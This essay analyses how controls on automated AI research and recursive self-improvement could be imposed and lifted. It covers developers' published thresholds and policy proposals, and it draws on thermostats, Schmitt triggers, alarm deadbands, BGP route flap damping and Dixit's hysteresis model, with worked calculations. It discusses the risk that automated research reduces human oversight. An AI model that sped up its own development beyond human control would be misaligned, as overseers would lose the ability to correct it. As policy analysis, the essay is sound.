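# Separate thresholds for imposing and lifting controls on automated AI research

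## What are trigger and release thresholds in AI controls?

A trigger threshold is the level or event at which someone imposes a restriction. A release threshold is the level or condition at which they lift it. Since late 2023, AI companies have published rules that tie restrictions to their systems' measured capabilities, but most of these rules have a trigger threshold and no clear release threshold. The lack of a clear release threshold matters most for automated AI research, in which AI systems build better AI systems, with or without human direction.

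The work being automated is ordinary research, such as writing the code that trains a model, running experiments and choosing which idea to try next. In its report on a July 2025 workshop, Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology defines automation more broadly, as any use of AI that speeds up progress in AI research. The narrower definition covers systems that carry out the tasks themselves, and such systems exist. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI*, OpenAI has announced an "automated research intern" that works under human direction and completes well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher several days. The company wants an automated AI researcher by March 2028.

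In a framework published in August 2026, the Institute for Progress (IFP), a US think tank, gives two reasons to restrict automated AI research. Faster research could bring forward dangers such as AI help with cyberattacks or biological weapons before anyone has built defences, and it could reduce human oversight. IFP acknowledges that the evidence of a speed-up is mixed. Anthropic's own benchmarking suggests that its recent models have set a steeper trend, but independent measurements by the research group Epoch AI showed no recent speed-up as of August 2026. Thresholds are appealing partly because of this uncertainty, since people who disagree about how fast the danger will grow may still agree on what to do if it reaches a given size.

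### A ladder of controls

Graduated controls are a ladder of increasingly strict restrictions that an authority imposes as the measured danger rises. The ladder below and its numbers are invented. Its measure of danger is how much AI speeds up AI research. At a speed-up of 2, a developer makes as much progress in six months as it would in a year without AI.

| Rung | Speed-up that triggers it | What the developer must do |
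|---|---|---|
| Reporting | 1.5 | Tell a regulator how much of its research AI systems do |
| Outside audit | 2 | Let independent auditors check those reports and the safeguards |
| Computing cap | 3 | Limit the computing power that AI agents use for capability research |
| Halt | 5 | Stop automated capability research |

AI agents are programs that pursue a task over many steps on their own, and capability research is work that improves what AI systems can do rather than their safety. As controls tighten, a developer knows at each point what comes next. But the table has no column for when controls are lifted, so a developer under the computing cap could not work out from it when the cap would end.

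### The vocabulary, on a thermostat

A household thermostat that runs an air conditioner is a close analogy for a control with separate trigger and release thresholds. Heat stands for the danger, and the running air conditioner stands for the restriction. The air conditioner starts when the room reaches 26 degrees, the trigger threshold, and stops when the room has cooled to 23, the release threshold. The three degrees between them are the band.

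An air conditioner that turns on at 26 degrees and off at 23 may be on or off at 24.5. It is on if the room is cooling from 26 and off if the room is warming from 23. This dependence on past states as well as the current reading is called hysteresis, and engineers build it in on purpose. If the owner sets both thresholds at 25, the air conditioner may start and stop every time somebody opens a door. Repeated switching without a lasting change in the temperature, or in the danger in the case of AI controls, is called flapping.

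The owner has other ways to set when the machine stops. A persistence requirement means a condition must hold for a set time before the control changes, so the room might have to stay at 23 or below for ten minutes. Engineers call the minimum time in one state a dwell time. A latch keeps the machine running until a person walks over and presses a button, whatever the temperature does in the meantime. An expiry date works like a timer that stops the machine at midnight unless someone presses the button again. The release variable is the quantity that determines when the machine stops. In an ordinary thermostat this is the room temperature, which also starts the machine, but an owner could instead let the machine stop once somebody has drawn the blinds.

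An air conditioner can switch off too early or too late. In a false release, it stops while the room is still hot, perhaps because its sensor sits in its own cold draught. In a late release, it keeps running for hours after the room has cooled. Most safeguards against one of these errors make the other more likely.

### The triggers that developers have written down

The second version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, from April 2025, treats AI self-improvement as one of three areas of severe risk, alongside cybersecurity and biological and chemical capabilities. It has two levels of danger, High and Critical. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities*, OpenAI must secure a system at the High level before deploying it.

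OpenAI's Critical level resembles the top rung of the ladder, and AI self-improvement reaches it if either of two conditions holds. The first, which OpenAI calls the leading indicator, is a superhuman research-scientist agent. The second, the lagging indicator, is AI causing a generational improvement in models, comparable to the step from OpenAI's o1 to its o3, in one fifth of the time that equivalent progress took in 2024 (for example, four weeks), "sustainably for several months". Once either condition holds, OpenAI is to halt further development until it has specified safeguards that meet a Critical standard.

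Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, uses a lower threshold, a sustained twofold speed-up caused by AI. *OpenAI's red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed*, a critical post on an AI-safety forum, compares the two companies' thresholds as 2x for Anthropic and 5x for OpenAI.

Both triggers require the speed-up to persist. OpenAI's says so explicitly, while Anthropic's uses the word "sustained". Some such requirement is hard to avoid with this type of trigger, because a speed-up is a rate and can't be measured from a single day. Even one fast month might only mean that a new model had just arrived, and measurements of AI progress are noisy enough to show a fast month by chance.

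The critic estimates how much progress developers could make before the trigger fires. If "several months" means six, and the pace jumps straight to five times that of 2024 and stays there, developers would make thirty months of progress at the old pace, which the critic rounds up to three years. If it means three, they would make fifteen months of progress. This difference supports the critic's other complaint, that OpenAI defined neither the waiting time nor a "generational" improvement. The critic would replace the whole condition with a halt when a model reaches a time horizon of two months, as measured by an independent body. The time horizon, a measure published by METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, is the length of task, in human working time, that a model completes half the time.

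OpenAI may change its wording. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) reported in August that the company was preparing another version of the framework as it paused its largest planned training run of one kind. The company paused the run over a different Critical level, the one for cybersecurity. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) cited preliminary evidence that the company's upcoming Astra model might meet that level.

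### Much on imposing, little on lifting

OpenAI's framework allows halted development to resume once safeguards meet the Critical standard. The critic objects that OpenAI never says what those safeguards are, so it has only promised to write a release condition. A separate clause lets OpenAI lower its own requirements if another developer releases a comparable system without comparable safeguards, provided that OpenAI acknowledges this publicly, stays more protective than the rival and judges that overall risk does not meaningfully rise. This would loosen a control because of what a competitor did, even though the danger was unchanged. The critic's own proposal is no better on this point, since it sets the reading at which development stops but not what would let it resume.

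Research on escalation rules in general shows the same imbalance. *Stress-testing AI incident escalation* (Gomez, Harré and colleagues, 2026) sets out eight criteria for deciding when an AI incident needs an international response and applies them to ten incidents, classifying each as "escalate", "alert" or "discard". Gomez and colleagues chose the eight from 27 candidates gathered from AI regulation, incident databases and established frameworks in fields such as public health and finance. None of the 27 concerns stepping down. The closest is the criterion on irreversibility, which covers whether people can contain the damage, regain control and restore both the technical systems and society to their earlier state. An official would want to know more or less the same things before ending an emergency, but the paper uses them only to decide whether to escalate.

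Gomez and colleagues studied incidents that existing rules fail to catch, so their silence on stepping down is a fair choice of scope and weak evidence by itself. They do, however, discuss triggers that would never switch off. Some harms, such as the psychological effects of chatbots on very large numbers of users, have no clear beginning or end, so they keep meeting the criteria on international spread indefinitely. The paper points out that a perpetual trigger makes escalation meaningless, while refusing to trigger hides the harm. It proposes escalating on change, for example on "sustained increases over defined windows". This is another persistence requirement that applies to escalation rather than stepping down.

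IFP's framework comes closer to a government control on research. It proposes that officials specify which automated research activities pose severe risks and set thresholds for them. If a developer crosses one, the government would encourage it to move computing power and staff out of those activities and into safety work, protection of society, or wider use of existing AI. A breach would only prompt "consideration" of such a move, and IFP does not argue that present conditions justify one. IFP proposes that the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a US government body, write guidelines covering risk thresholds, required levels of human oversight, and the division of resources between capability and safety research. It does not list a level at which the resources may go back. IFP does say that the reassigned researchers could solve safety problems and so allow automated research to continue,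 which suggests that the control would end when the problems are solved, but it does not spell out who would judge that or by what test.

The wording of a trigger can unintentionally prevent a control from ever being lifted. The AI Incident Reporting Act of June 2026, a bill that IFP describes, would require reports about an internal model that "has demonstrated the ability to materially accelerate or automate" AI research. Once a model has demonstrated that ability, it will always meet this condition. A permanent trigger may do little harm when it only requires reporting, but the same wording in a cap or halt would make the restriction permanent for that model.

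The most definite numbers come from Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who published five principles for legislation on 30 November in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). One is a speed limit on recursive self-improvement, in which AI models build their own successors. Amodei wants a waiting period of 60 to 90 days before a new frontier model may help build a more capable one, and he compares it to a control rod, the part that slows a nuclear reactor (Gupta, *Anthropic CEO calls for AI ‘speed limits’, delays next frontier model*). Anthropic has adopted a 14-day wait for itself, which Amodei says could grow (The Straits Times, *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*, 2026).

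The control is a waiting period that starts when a new model exists and ends after a set number of days. No public proposal for a government control on automated AI research seems to include a measured level of danger at which the control would end.

### Four ways a release can differ from its trigger

The simplest way to separate the two thresholds is to set them at different levels of the same measure. A regulator could cap a developer's computing power when automation speeds up its research by a factor of 3, and lift the cap only when the speed-up falls to 2. A developer at 2.5 would then be capped only if it had reached 3 and had not since fallen to 2. This works only with a measure that can fall. A speed-up can, because it is a rate and a developer may run out of easy gains. The models' abilities are much less likely to fall.

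A regulator could also keep a single level and add a persistence requirement, so that the cap ends only after the measure has stayed below 3 for, say, six months. OpenAI and Anthropic already use persistence requirements, but theirs delay the start of a restriction. A cautious designer would probably require a longer wait before lifting a restriction than before imposing one, because starting a halt six months late allows six more months of dangerous work, while ending it six months late loses time and money, possibly a lot of both.

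The release can depend on a different variable from the trigger. OpenAI's halt begins with a measure of pace and ends with a judgement about safeguards. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, also dated 30 November, again makes passing a capability threshold conditional on demonstrated safeguards, and again gives no number. Amodei's waiting period uses elapsed time, as an expiry date does. Unlike a persistence requirement, it runs regardless of what is measured in the meantime. Sixty days will pass whether or not anyone has found out how the new model behaves, so the value of a time-based release depends on the work people do during the wait.

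Finally, a control can stay on until a person decides to lift it, which makes it a latch. *Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development* (2025) cites a call by international scientists for a red line of this type, under which no AI system may improve itself without explicit human approval. OpenAI has taken a similar position on fully autonomous self-improvement. Business Today's *OpenAI warns of autonomous AI risks, urges to set global rules* quotes the company as saying that whether to proceed must depend on preserving human control and on "informed democratic choices". No reading can release a latch, so it cannot switch on and off repeatedly by itself. When it is released depends on who makes the decision. A company that loses money in every week of a halt has reason to lift it early, while an official whom the public would blame for an accident has reason to leave it on.

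## Why does a single threshold make a control flap?

A control tied to a measurement can flap, meaning that it is repeatedly imposed and lifted. With a single threshold, the control switches each time the reading crosses that level, and this can keep happening for two reasons. Noise in the measurement can put readings on both sides of the threshold while the true value stays the same. The control can also lower the reading by working, so that the reading rises again as soon as someone lifts the control. Separate thresholds help in both cases, but the second may need a much wider gap between them than the first.

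### The Schmitt trigger

A digital circuit has to turn a varying voltage into one of two outputs, high or low. The simplest device for this is a comparator, which gives a high output whenever the input is above a fixed reference, say 3 volts. If the input rises slowly through 3 volts with a tenth of a volt of noise on it, the output may switch back and forth several times.

Otto Schmitt, an American student of the nervous system, devised the remedy in 1934, when he was 21. According to All About Circuits' *The Schmitt Trigger*, he built a circuit from vacuum tubes that imitated a nerve. Modern versions feed part of the comparator's output back to its input. Engineers call this positive feedback because it reinforces what the circuit has just done. Suppose the output is either 0 or 5 volts, and the circuit adds a tenth of it to the input before comparing the sum with 3 volts.

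1. While the output is low, the circuit adds nothing, so the output goes high when the input reaches 3 volts.
2. The output jumps to 5 volts and the circuit starts adding half a volt. The sum is now 3.5, and a ripple of a tenth of a volt cannot bring it back below 3.
3. The output stays high until the input itself falls below 2.5 volts, which takes the sum below 3.
4. The output drops to 0, the extra half volt disappears, and the sum falls to 2.5. The ripple cannot reverse this change either.

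The circuit has a trigger threshold of 3 volts and a release threshold of 2.5, which leaves a band of half a volt between them. All About Circuits' *An Introduction to Schmitt Triggers and the Legacy of Otto Schmitt* (2017) gives contact bounce as a typical use. When someone presses a switch, the contacts touch and separate several times before they settle, and the circuit turns this burst into a single change. The circuit does not measure the input any better than the comparator did, and ripple much larger than the band would still switch it.

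### Flapping from noise

Suppose a regulator publishes a monthly automation index that measures, from 0 to 100, how much AI research AI systems do on their own. The true value stays at 50. Each reading contains a random error, independent from month to month, with a standard deviation of 5, so about two thirds of the readings fall between 45 and 55. A cap on computing power applies whenever the reading is 50 or more.

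With that one threshold, each reading is equally likely to fall above or below it. There is a one-half chance that this month's reading falls on the opposite side from last month's. The cap therefore changes about six times a year, even though nothing about the developer's research has changed.

Suppose the regulator keeps the trigger at 50 but lifts the cap only after a reading below 40. A reading that low is two standard deviations below the true value and has a 2.3% chance of occurring in any month, so the first false release comes after 44 months on average. Since the trigger is still 50, the cap then returns within about two months. The regulator switches the cap twice in 46 months, compared with about 23 times under the single threshold.

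A persistence requirement adds much more protection. If the regulator needs two readings in a row below 40, and the chance of one such reading is p, the average wait W has a short derivation. The first low reading takes 1/p months on average. The next month either brings a second one, with chance p, or sends the count back to the start. So W = 1/p + 1 + (1 − p)W, which gives

W = (1 + p) / p²

With p at 2.275%, the average wait for a false release is about 1,976 months, or 165 years.

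The regulator pays for this when the danger really does fall. The same formula gives the waits for other true values.

| True value of the index | Average wait for one reading below 40 | Average wait for two in a row |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 44 months | 1,976 months |
| 45 | 6.3 months | 46 months |
| 40 | 2 months | 6 months |
| 35 | 1.2 months | 2.6 months |
| 30 | 1.0 month | 2.1 months |

If the true value falls to 40, the second reading raises the expected wait from 2 months to 6. After a large fall, it adds only about a month. But if the true value is 45, which is below the trigger and still inside the band, a developer under the cap would wait nearly four years for it to be lifted.

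A developer whose true value is 45 could also be capped by mistake. Its readings reach 50 in about 16% of months, so it would wait a little over six months on average before being capped, and then 46 months for release. It would spend about 88% of its time under the cap even though its true value never reached the trigger. With a single threshold it would spend about 16% of its time capped, in short periods. The regulator could require two readings in a row at the trigger as well, but then a developer whose true value had reached 50 would go uncapped for six months on average instead of two. Whether a developer at 45 is safe enough to release depends on how far apart the thresholds should be, which can't be settled by looking at noise alone.

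All of these figures assume that one month's error is independent of the next, which is unlikely for measurements of AI. A test that suits the current models badly will suit them just as badly next month, and the same team will probably run it in the same way. If half of all low readings are followed by another low one, the average wait for two in a row drops from 1,976 months to about 174. If the error never changes, the second reading adds nothing, and the regulator would do better to get a reading from a different test.

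### Flapping from feedback

Flapping can also happen when the index has no error and the cap works. The cap leaves AI agents with less computing power, so they do less of the research and the index falls. The regulator lifts the cap in response, the agents get their computing power back, and the index rises to where it was.

Four quantities decide whether this happens. Let T be the trigger and b the band, so that the regulator lifts the cap when the reading goes below T − b. Let U be the level of the index with no cap, which lies above T, and let D be the amount by which the cap lowers it. Under the cap the index settles at U − D. The regulator will therefore lift the cap if U − D is less than T − b, which is the same as

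D > (U − T) + b

Once the cap is off, the index returns to U, above the trigger, and the cycle starts again.

With a trigger of 50, a band of 10, an uncontrolled level of 55 and a cap that lowers the index by 20, the right-hand side is 5 + 10 = 15. The cap's effect of 20 is larger, so the control cycles. The index falls to 35 under the cap, which is below the release threshold of 40, and climbs back to 55 when the cap is lifted. To stop the cycle, the band would have to be at least 15. A band of 15 puts the release threshold at 35, exactly where the index settles under the cap, so it is only just wide enough even with perfect readings. With monthly errors included, half the readings under the cap would fall below 35, and the regulator would need a wider band.

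A persistence requirement does not stop this kind of flapping. The index stays at 35 for as long as the cap lasts, so it will satisfy a waiting period of any length. Requiring six months below 40 would only make each cycle about six months longer.

How much a control lowers the index that triggers it depends on its rung of the ladder. A duty to report leaves the index nearly unchanged, so D is close to zero and the formula predicts no cycle. A computing cap has to lower the index to be useful. A complete halt to automated research takes the index to zero, which is below any release threshold, so no band can prevent flapping. The decision to lift a halt must therefore depend on some other variable or be left to a person.

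A household thermostat also cycles this way, which is acceptable because the equipment it controls is meant to run in bursts and a room that warms up can be cooled again. Epidemic lockdowns can cycle because they reduce the case counts that justified them. Cycling is harder to accept for automated research because a developer keeps whatever it discovered in the months the cap was off.

A regulator could use its own records to tell whether noise or feedback is causing the flapping. With noise alone, the average reading is about the same whether the control is on or off, whereas feedback makes readings lower when the control is on (35, compared with 55 when it is off, in the worked case).

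### Limiting how often a control may switch

A regulator could also limit switching directly by setting a minimum dwell time, the period a control must stay on or off before it can change again. Control theorists have studied dwell times because switching can itself do harm. A machine that is stable under each of two control settings may still become unstable if it is switched rapidly between them. A long enough dwell time prevents this.

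Hespanha and Morse (1999), in *Stability of Switched Systems with Average Dwell-Time*, proved that the minimum gap need not hold every time. It is enough that switching is slow on average. If N is the number of switches in any period of length L, they require

N ≤ N₀ + L / τ

where τ is the average dwell time and N₀, the "chatter bound", allows for an occasional burst. With an average dwell time of six months and a chatter bound of 2, a control could switch at most 6 times in any two years and 12 times in any five. Their theorem states that if every one of the settings is stable, and τ is long enough, the switched system is stable too, whatever the value of N₀. It covers linear systems and some classes of nonlinear ones.

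Hespanha and Morse then connected the result to hysteresis. In their example, a supervisor chooses among several controllers for a machine whose behaviour it knows only roughly, and it switches only when another controller's error score is better by a set factor. Earlier proofs had depended on showing that the switching eventually stops, which it rarely does when there is noise. Hespanha and Morse showed that with this kind of hysteresis, the switching can continue forever and still be slow enough on average for the result to apply. Raising the factor lengthens the average time between switches.

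The theorem assumes that each state is safe to stay in, which is the point in dispute for controls on automated research. If unrestricted research is dangerous at the current level, slow switching makes each dangerous period longer. Hespanha and Morse similarly warn that a fixed dwell time, which keeps every controller in place for a minimum period, can hold a bad one there too long. In some nonlinear systems, the system may go out of bounds before the period ends. In an AI rule, the risky version would be a minimum time off, because it would stop a regulator from reimposing a control it had lifted by mistake. A minimum time on has a smaller downside, at least for safety.

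The gap between switches also has to be chosen more carefully if it only has to hold on average. Della Rossa and Tanwani (2025), in *Converse Lyapunov Results for Stability of Switched Systems with Average Dwell-Time*, give a counterexample in which a gap that is long enough as a strict minimum is too short as an average.

### What factory alarms give up for fewer false alarms

Industrial plants can face the noise problem in thousands of alarms, because each sensor may have its own. When a fault begins, noise carries the measured variable back and forth across the alarm limit before it settles, so the alarm repeatedly sounds and clears, which engineers call chattering. To reduce it, they use a deadband, which is a gap between the limits for sounding and clearing the alarm, and a delay timer, which requires a crossing to persist for a set number of samples.

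*Computing Detection Delays in Industrial Alarm Systems* (Adnan, Izadi and Chen, 2011) calculates how much these devices add to detection delay, the time between the start of a fault and the alarm. In its worked example, normal readings average 0 with a variance of 1, and readings during a fault average 2 with a variance of 2. The alarm limit is 0.67, where false alarms and missed alarms are about equally common, and the timer is the same for raising and clearing the alarm.

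| Samples in a row needed | False alarm rate | Average detection delay |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25.26% | 0.21 samples |
| 2 | 13.76% | 1.26 samples |
| 3 | 6.37% | 2.89 samples |
| 4 | 2.63% | 5.04 samples |
| 5 | 1.01% | 7.66 samples |

Each extra sample removes fewer false alarms than the one before and adds more delay. Adnan and colleagues set limits of 4% false alarms, 3% missed alarms and a delay of 6 samples, and only the timer of 4 met all three. A simulation of 5,000 runs gave 2.58%, 2.84% and 4.92 samples, close to the calculated values. Under their procedure, the designer relaxes the limits if no timer meets them.

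Collecting five samples takes seconds in a plant that takes readings every second, but five months with a monthly index. Switching to weekly readings may not help a regulator much, because readings of the same few models would probably share much of their error, and the calculation assumes that samples are independent. It also assumes that the designer knows from past data what both normal and faulty readings look like, but nobody has index readings from a period when automated research was out of control.

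The choice of limit matters as much as the timer. Naghoosi, Izadi and Chen (2011), in *A Study on the Relation between Alarm Deadbands and Optimal Alarm Limits*, looked at the deadband and the alarm limit together, because a designer who changes one may need to move the other. In the automation index, a lower release threshold delays lifting the cap but not imposing it, since the trigger stays at 50. A timer on the trigger would delay imposing the cap.

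### Route flap damping, a test on the internet

Internet engineers have tried separate thresholds on a very large scale, with mixed results. The internet consists of many networks, whose border routers use the Border Gateway Protocol (BGP) to exchange information about which blocks of addresses they can reach. A router that loses a route withdraws it, and announces it again when the route comes back. In the early 1990s some routes came and went constantly, often because of a faulty link, and each change made work for many routers in turn. An overloaded router could fail and add to the load on its neighbours. Engineers called this problem route flap.

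*BGP Route Flap Damping* (RFC 2439; Villamizar, Chandra and Govindan, 1998) sets out the standard remedy. A router keeps a penalty score for every route. Each withdrawal adds a fixed amount to the score, which decays with a half-life measured in minutes. When the score goes above one limit, the router suppresses the route, meaning that it stops using it. When the score falls below a second, lower limit, the router uses the route again. No suppression can last longer than a set maximum time.

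Villamizar and colleagues wanted routes with a good record to recover quickly from a rare failure and routes with a bad record to wait longer. Nobody can observe a route's future stability, so they estimated it with a score based on recent history, in which old failures count for less. The score combines a band with a persistence requirement, since it falls only while the route goes without further changes.

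The score's half-life has to be much longer than the interval between flaps. Villamizar and colleagues give the example of a ten-minute half-life and a route that fails exactly every ten minutes. Each failure adds 1 to the score, which halves before the next failure, so it peaks at 1, then 1.5, then 1.75, and never reaches 2. A limit of 2 or more would therefore let the route flap forever. Similarly, a regulator that considered only breaches from the last six months could miss a developer that crossed the line once a year.

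*Route Flap Damping Exacerbates Internet Routing Convergence* (Mao, Govindan and colleagues, 2002) lists the default settings of the two main router makers. Cisco added 1,000 to a route's penalty for each withdrawal, suppressed the route when the penalty rose above 2,000 and reused it when the penalty fell below 750. The penalty had a half-life of 15 minutes, and suppression lasted at most 60 minutes. Juniper's suppress limit was 3,000, and it also added 1,000 when a route came back. *Making Route Flap Damping Usable* (Pelsser, Bush and colleagues, 2014) gives the same limits, half-life and maximum.

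With the Cisco settings, a route that is withdrawn three times, two minutes apart, has a score of 1,000 after the first withdrawal and 1,912 after the second. The third takes it to 1,000 + 912 + 831 = 2,743, and the router suppresses the route. The score must then decay to 750, which takes

15 × log₂(2,743 / 750) ≈ 28 minutes

This agrees with the figure of just over 28 minutes that Mao and colleagues give for the same case. If the router reused the route at 2,000, the level at which it suppresses routes, the wait would be about 7 minutes, and another withdrawal soon afterwards would suppress the route again. The gap between the two thresholds accounts for the other 21 minutes.

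Mao and colleagues then found that damping could penalize sound routes. When a router loses a route, it tries the alternatives it has heard about, one after another, before it treats the destination as unreachable, and it may send its neighbours an update each time. In their example of five interconnected routers, a single withdrawal caused one of them to send four messages to a router outside the group, three announcing new routes and one withdrawing the route. This brought the outside router's score for the route to almost 2,500, so it suppressed the route for at least 15 minutes. It had no other route to the destination and could not reach it during that time.

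In the simulations, one withdrawal followed by one announcement could keep a route out of use for up to 60 minutes if the group of routers was large enough. Without damping, the route was back in less than 30 seconds. Sixty minutes is the maximum suppression time, so in the worst cases the restriction ended because it reached that maximum, not because the route's penalty had fallen to the reuse limit.

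The fault was that the routers scored four messages from one event as four signs of instability, much as correlated errors made one bad month look like two. A regulator could make a similar mistake with AI controls by separately counting every indicator that crossed its threshold. One new model might simultaneously raise a benchmark score, the share of code that AI writes and the developer's own estimate of its speed-up, and a rule that treated these as three breaches would exaggerate the change.

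Later work supported the criticism. Pei, Massey and Zhang found that damping worked as intended only when a route flapped persistently. After a few flaps, the network took longer to settle than it should have.

RIPE, a forum for European network operators, at first "strongly recommended" damping and was slow to change its advice. A 2002 message to its routing group, *Route Flap Damping*, welcomed the paper by Mao and colleagues and acknowledged that RIPE's guidance had described the effect, less clearly, since early 1998. A speaker who presented the findings at a RIPE meeting suggested a higher suppress limit and gentler treatment for routes with no alternative. *RIPE Routing Working Group Recommendations On Route-flap Damping* (Smith and Panigl, 2006) reversed the advice. By then routers were powerful enough that the load from flapping hardly mattered, and RIPE advised providers against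 damping with the existing software because the cure had become "worse than the disease". Pelsser and colleagues reported in 2014 that many operators had turned damping off.

RIPE revised its position again in 2013, after an experiment with different suppress limits. The measurements were the number of address blocks each limit suppressed at some point and how much each limit reduced routing changes, or churn, compared with no damping.

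| Suppress limit | Address blocks suppressed | Reduction in churn |
|---|---|---|
| 2,000 (the default) | 14% | 47% |
| 6,000 | 2.1% | 19% |
| 12,000 | 0.63% | 11.26% |

At a threshold of 6,000, operators would keep about two fifths of the benefit and suppress less than a sixth as many blocks. RIPE took this to mean a lower risk of suppressing well-behaved routes, although the table does not distinguish these from unstable ones. Pelsser and colleagues likewise concluded that changing a few constants could make damping usable without changing the algorithm.

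A higher suppress limit catches fewer routes by mistake, but it also keeps the routes that still cross it out of use for longer. If the reuse limit stays at 750, a route that has just passed a suppress limit of 2,000 is out of use for at least 21 minutes, and one that has just passed a limit of 6,000 is out of use for at least 45.

Changing the default in the routers was harder. RIPE considered asking manufacturers to raise it to 6,000, but worried that this would surprise operators who relied on the old value. Extreme Networks' *BGP4 Route Flap Dampening*, a manual for another maker's equipment, gives the defaults as 2,000, 750 and 15 minutes.

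## How far apart should the two thresholds be?

Internet operators found workable thresholds by adjusting them on live networks. Regulators cannot experiment that freely with controls on AI research, so they need a way to calculate the distance between thresholds. Economists have a method that weighs the losses from switching, which are smaller when the thresholds are far apart, against the losses from leaving a control in the wrong state, which are smaller when they are close together.

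### A firm that stays shut or stays open

In *Entry and Exit Decisions under Uncertainty* (1989), the economist Avinash Dixit considered a firm that must decide when to open and close as the price of its product changes unpredictably. The firm can't recover the cost of opening by closing. Dixit's solution is a pair of trigger prices, a higher one for opening and a lower one for closing.

Suppose a small factory spends $100 on wages and materials for each unit, makes one unit a month, and costs $1,000 to open. Interest is 1% a month, or $10 on the opening cost. The elementary rule, which economists call Marshallian after Alfred Marshall, is to open when the price is above $110 and close when it is below $100. But if the price typically moves by $5 a month, up as often as down, the best rule is to open at about $134 and close at about $76. (These figures come from the method derived below,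 with interest included. Dixit let the price move by percentages, which changes the numbers but not the pattern.)

At $120 the firm would cover all its costs if it opened, but it does better to wait because the price may fall and leave it with a useless $1,000 factory. At $90 an open firm loses $10 a month but stays open, because if it closed, it would have to pay the $1,000 again to reopen when the price recovered. Because of this hysteresis, a brief rise to $140 can lead a firm to open and still be open years after the price has returned to $110.

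A regulator has a similar choice, with the restriction in place of the open factory.

### Deriving the band for a restriction

Let x be the restriction's net benefit per month, in millions of dollars. It is positive when the harm the restriction prevents is worth more than the research it delays. Suppose x follows a random walk without drift, with variance s² per month, and that imposing or lifting the restriction costs K each time. Suppose also that there is no discounting, so a dollar next year counts the same as a dollar today. Since the problem is symmetrical, the regulator should impose the restriction when x rises to some level h and lift it when x falls to −h.

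We can find h by comparing two regulators who face the same x, one with the restriction in place and one without. Let D(x) be how much better off the first is if both follow the best rule from then on.

**The equation inside the band.** Neither regulator acts while x is between −h and +h. In a short time dt the first gains x·dt from having the restriction. Meanwhile x moves, and D moves with it. Upward and downward moves cancel on average, except for the effect of the curvature of D, which contributes (s²/2)D″(x)·dt. Today's advantage must equal what the first regulator collects now plus the average advantage that remains, so these two terms add up to zero:

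(s²/2) D″(x) + x = 0

Integrating twice gives D(x) = cx − x³/(3s²), where c is still unknown. The other constant of integration is zero because of the symmetry.

At +h, imposing the restriction is worth exactly K to the regulator, so D(h) = K. At −h, lifting it is worth exactly K, so D(−h) = −K.

Above +h, a regulator without the restriction would impose it at once and incur K, so D stays at K however high x goes. The curve inside the band must join this flat line smoothly, with D′(h) = 0, because if the two met at an angle, the regulator could do better by moving the threshold a little. Inside the band, D′(x) = c − x²/s², so c = h²/s².

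Putting the last two steps together gives

D(h) = h³/s² − h³/(3s²) = 2h³/(3s²) = K

and therefore

h = (3s²K/2)^(1/3)

With s = 1 and K = 18, the bracket is 27 and h is 3. The regulator imposes the restriction when it is worth $3 million a month and lifts it when it costs a net $3 million a month, so the band is $6 million a month wide. Raising the cost K eightfold, to 144, makes the bracket 216 and h 6, which doubles the band to $12 million a month.

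| Cost of each switch, K | Impose at | Lift at | Band | Median time from imposing to lifting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.25 | 1.5 | −1.5 | 3 | 20 months |
| 18 | 3 | −3 | 6 | 79 months |
| 144 | 6 | −6 | 12 | 317 months |

The last column gives the time within which a random walk with no drift has a 50% chance of crossing the whole band. This time grows with the square of the band's width, so a slightly wider band can make restrictions last much longer.

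The cube root also means that even a tiny cost produces a noticeable band. Reducing K to 0.018, a thousandth of its middle-case value, reduces h only to 0.3, a tenth of its middle-case value. Dixit (1991), in *Analytical Approximations in Models of Hysteresis*, used approximations of this kind to explain why hysteresis matters even when a decision is only slightly costly to reverse. For the same reason, a large error in a regulator's estimate of K causes a much smaller error in the width of the band. An estimate twice the true figure makes the band 26% too wide, and one ten times the true figure makes it a little over twice as wide as it should be.

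To use this result, the regulator has to convert x into something measurable. Suppose a computing cap breaks even when AI speeds up a developer's research by a factor of 2.5, and each increase of 1 in that factor adds $6 million a month to the cap's net benefit. Then an h of 3 ($3 million a month) corresponds to a change of 0.5 in the factor, so the regulator would impose the cap when the factor reaches 3 and lift it when the factor falls to 2.

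### Why it pays to wait

Financial traders have the same problem when a signal predicts price changes and every trade has a cost. *Optimal Trading with Linear Costs* (De Lataillade, Deremble and colleagues, 2012) derives the same formula for a trader who always holds either the largest permitted position or its opposite, and gives an intuition for why h has the value it does.

Suppose h = 3 and x is 2.9. One regulator imposes the restriction now and another waits until x reaches 3. Until x leaves the band, the early regulator collects an average of 0.57 more in benefits. If x leaves at the top, the late regulator also pays 18 to impose the restriction, so acting early has cost nothing extra. If x leaves at the bottom, which has a 1 in 60 chance, the early regulator has paid 18 to impose the restriction and 18 to lift it, while the late one has paid nothing. The expected loss from acting early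 is therefore 36/60, or 0.60, so waiting is slightly better at 2.9. The two choices are equally good at 3.

It is a flawed shortcut to add up the benefits that the restriction would bring if it stayed on for good and impose it once they exceed K. *Optimal multi-asset trading with linear costs* (2019) explains that the same approach falls short for a trader because a decision taken now affects later trades and their costs. De Lataillade and colleagues attribute the mistake to defining the future gain as if the trader would hold the position for good.

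They checked their solution by simulating a long random path, trying a range of thresholds on it and keeping the most profitable. The results agreed well except at the extremes. One failure matters here: the formula is unreliable unless x moves in steps that are small compared with h. For example, if K is 1 and x moves by 3 a month, the formula gives an h of 2.4, but a regulator who reviews the control monthly should never wait beyond x = 1, because one month's benefit then covers the cost K.

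### When imposing and lifting cost different amounts

Suppose imposing costs A and lifting costs B. The equation inside the band does not change. The slope of D is still c − x²/s², which is zero at two points equally far from zero, so the thresholds are still +h and −h. What changes is that the second constant of integration is no longer zero. It drops out when the two value conditions, D(h) = A and D(−h) = −B, are subtracted:

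D(h) − D(−h) = 4h³/(3s²) = A + B

The costs of imposing and lifting a restriction affect the thresholds only through their sum. A restriction that costs 30 to impose and 6 to lift has the same thresholds as one that costs 18 each way. The regulator incurs the two costs in alternation, so over many years it makes no difference which is larger.

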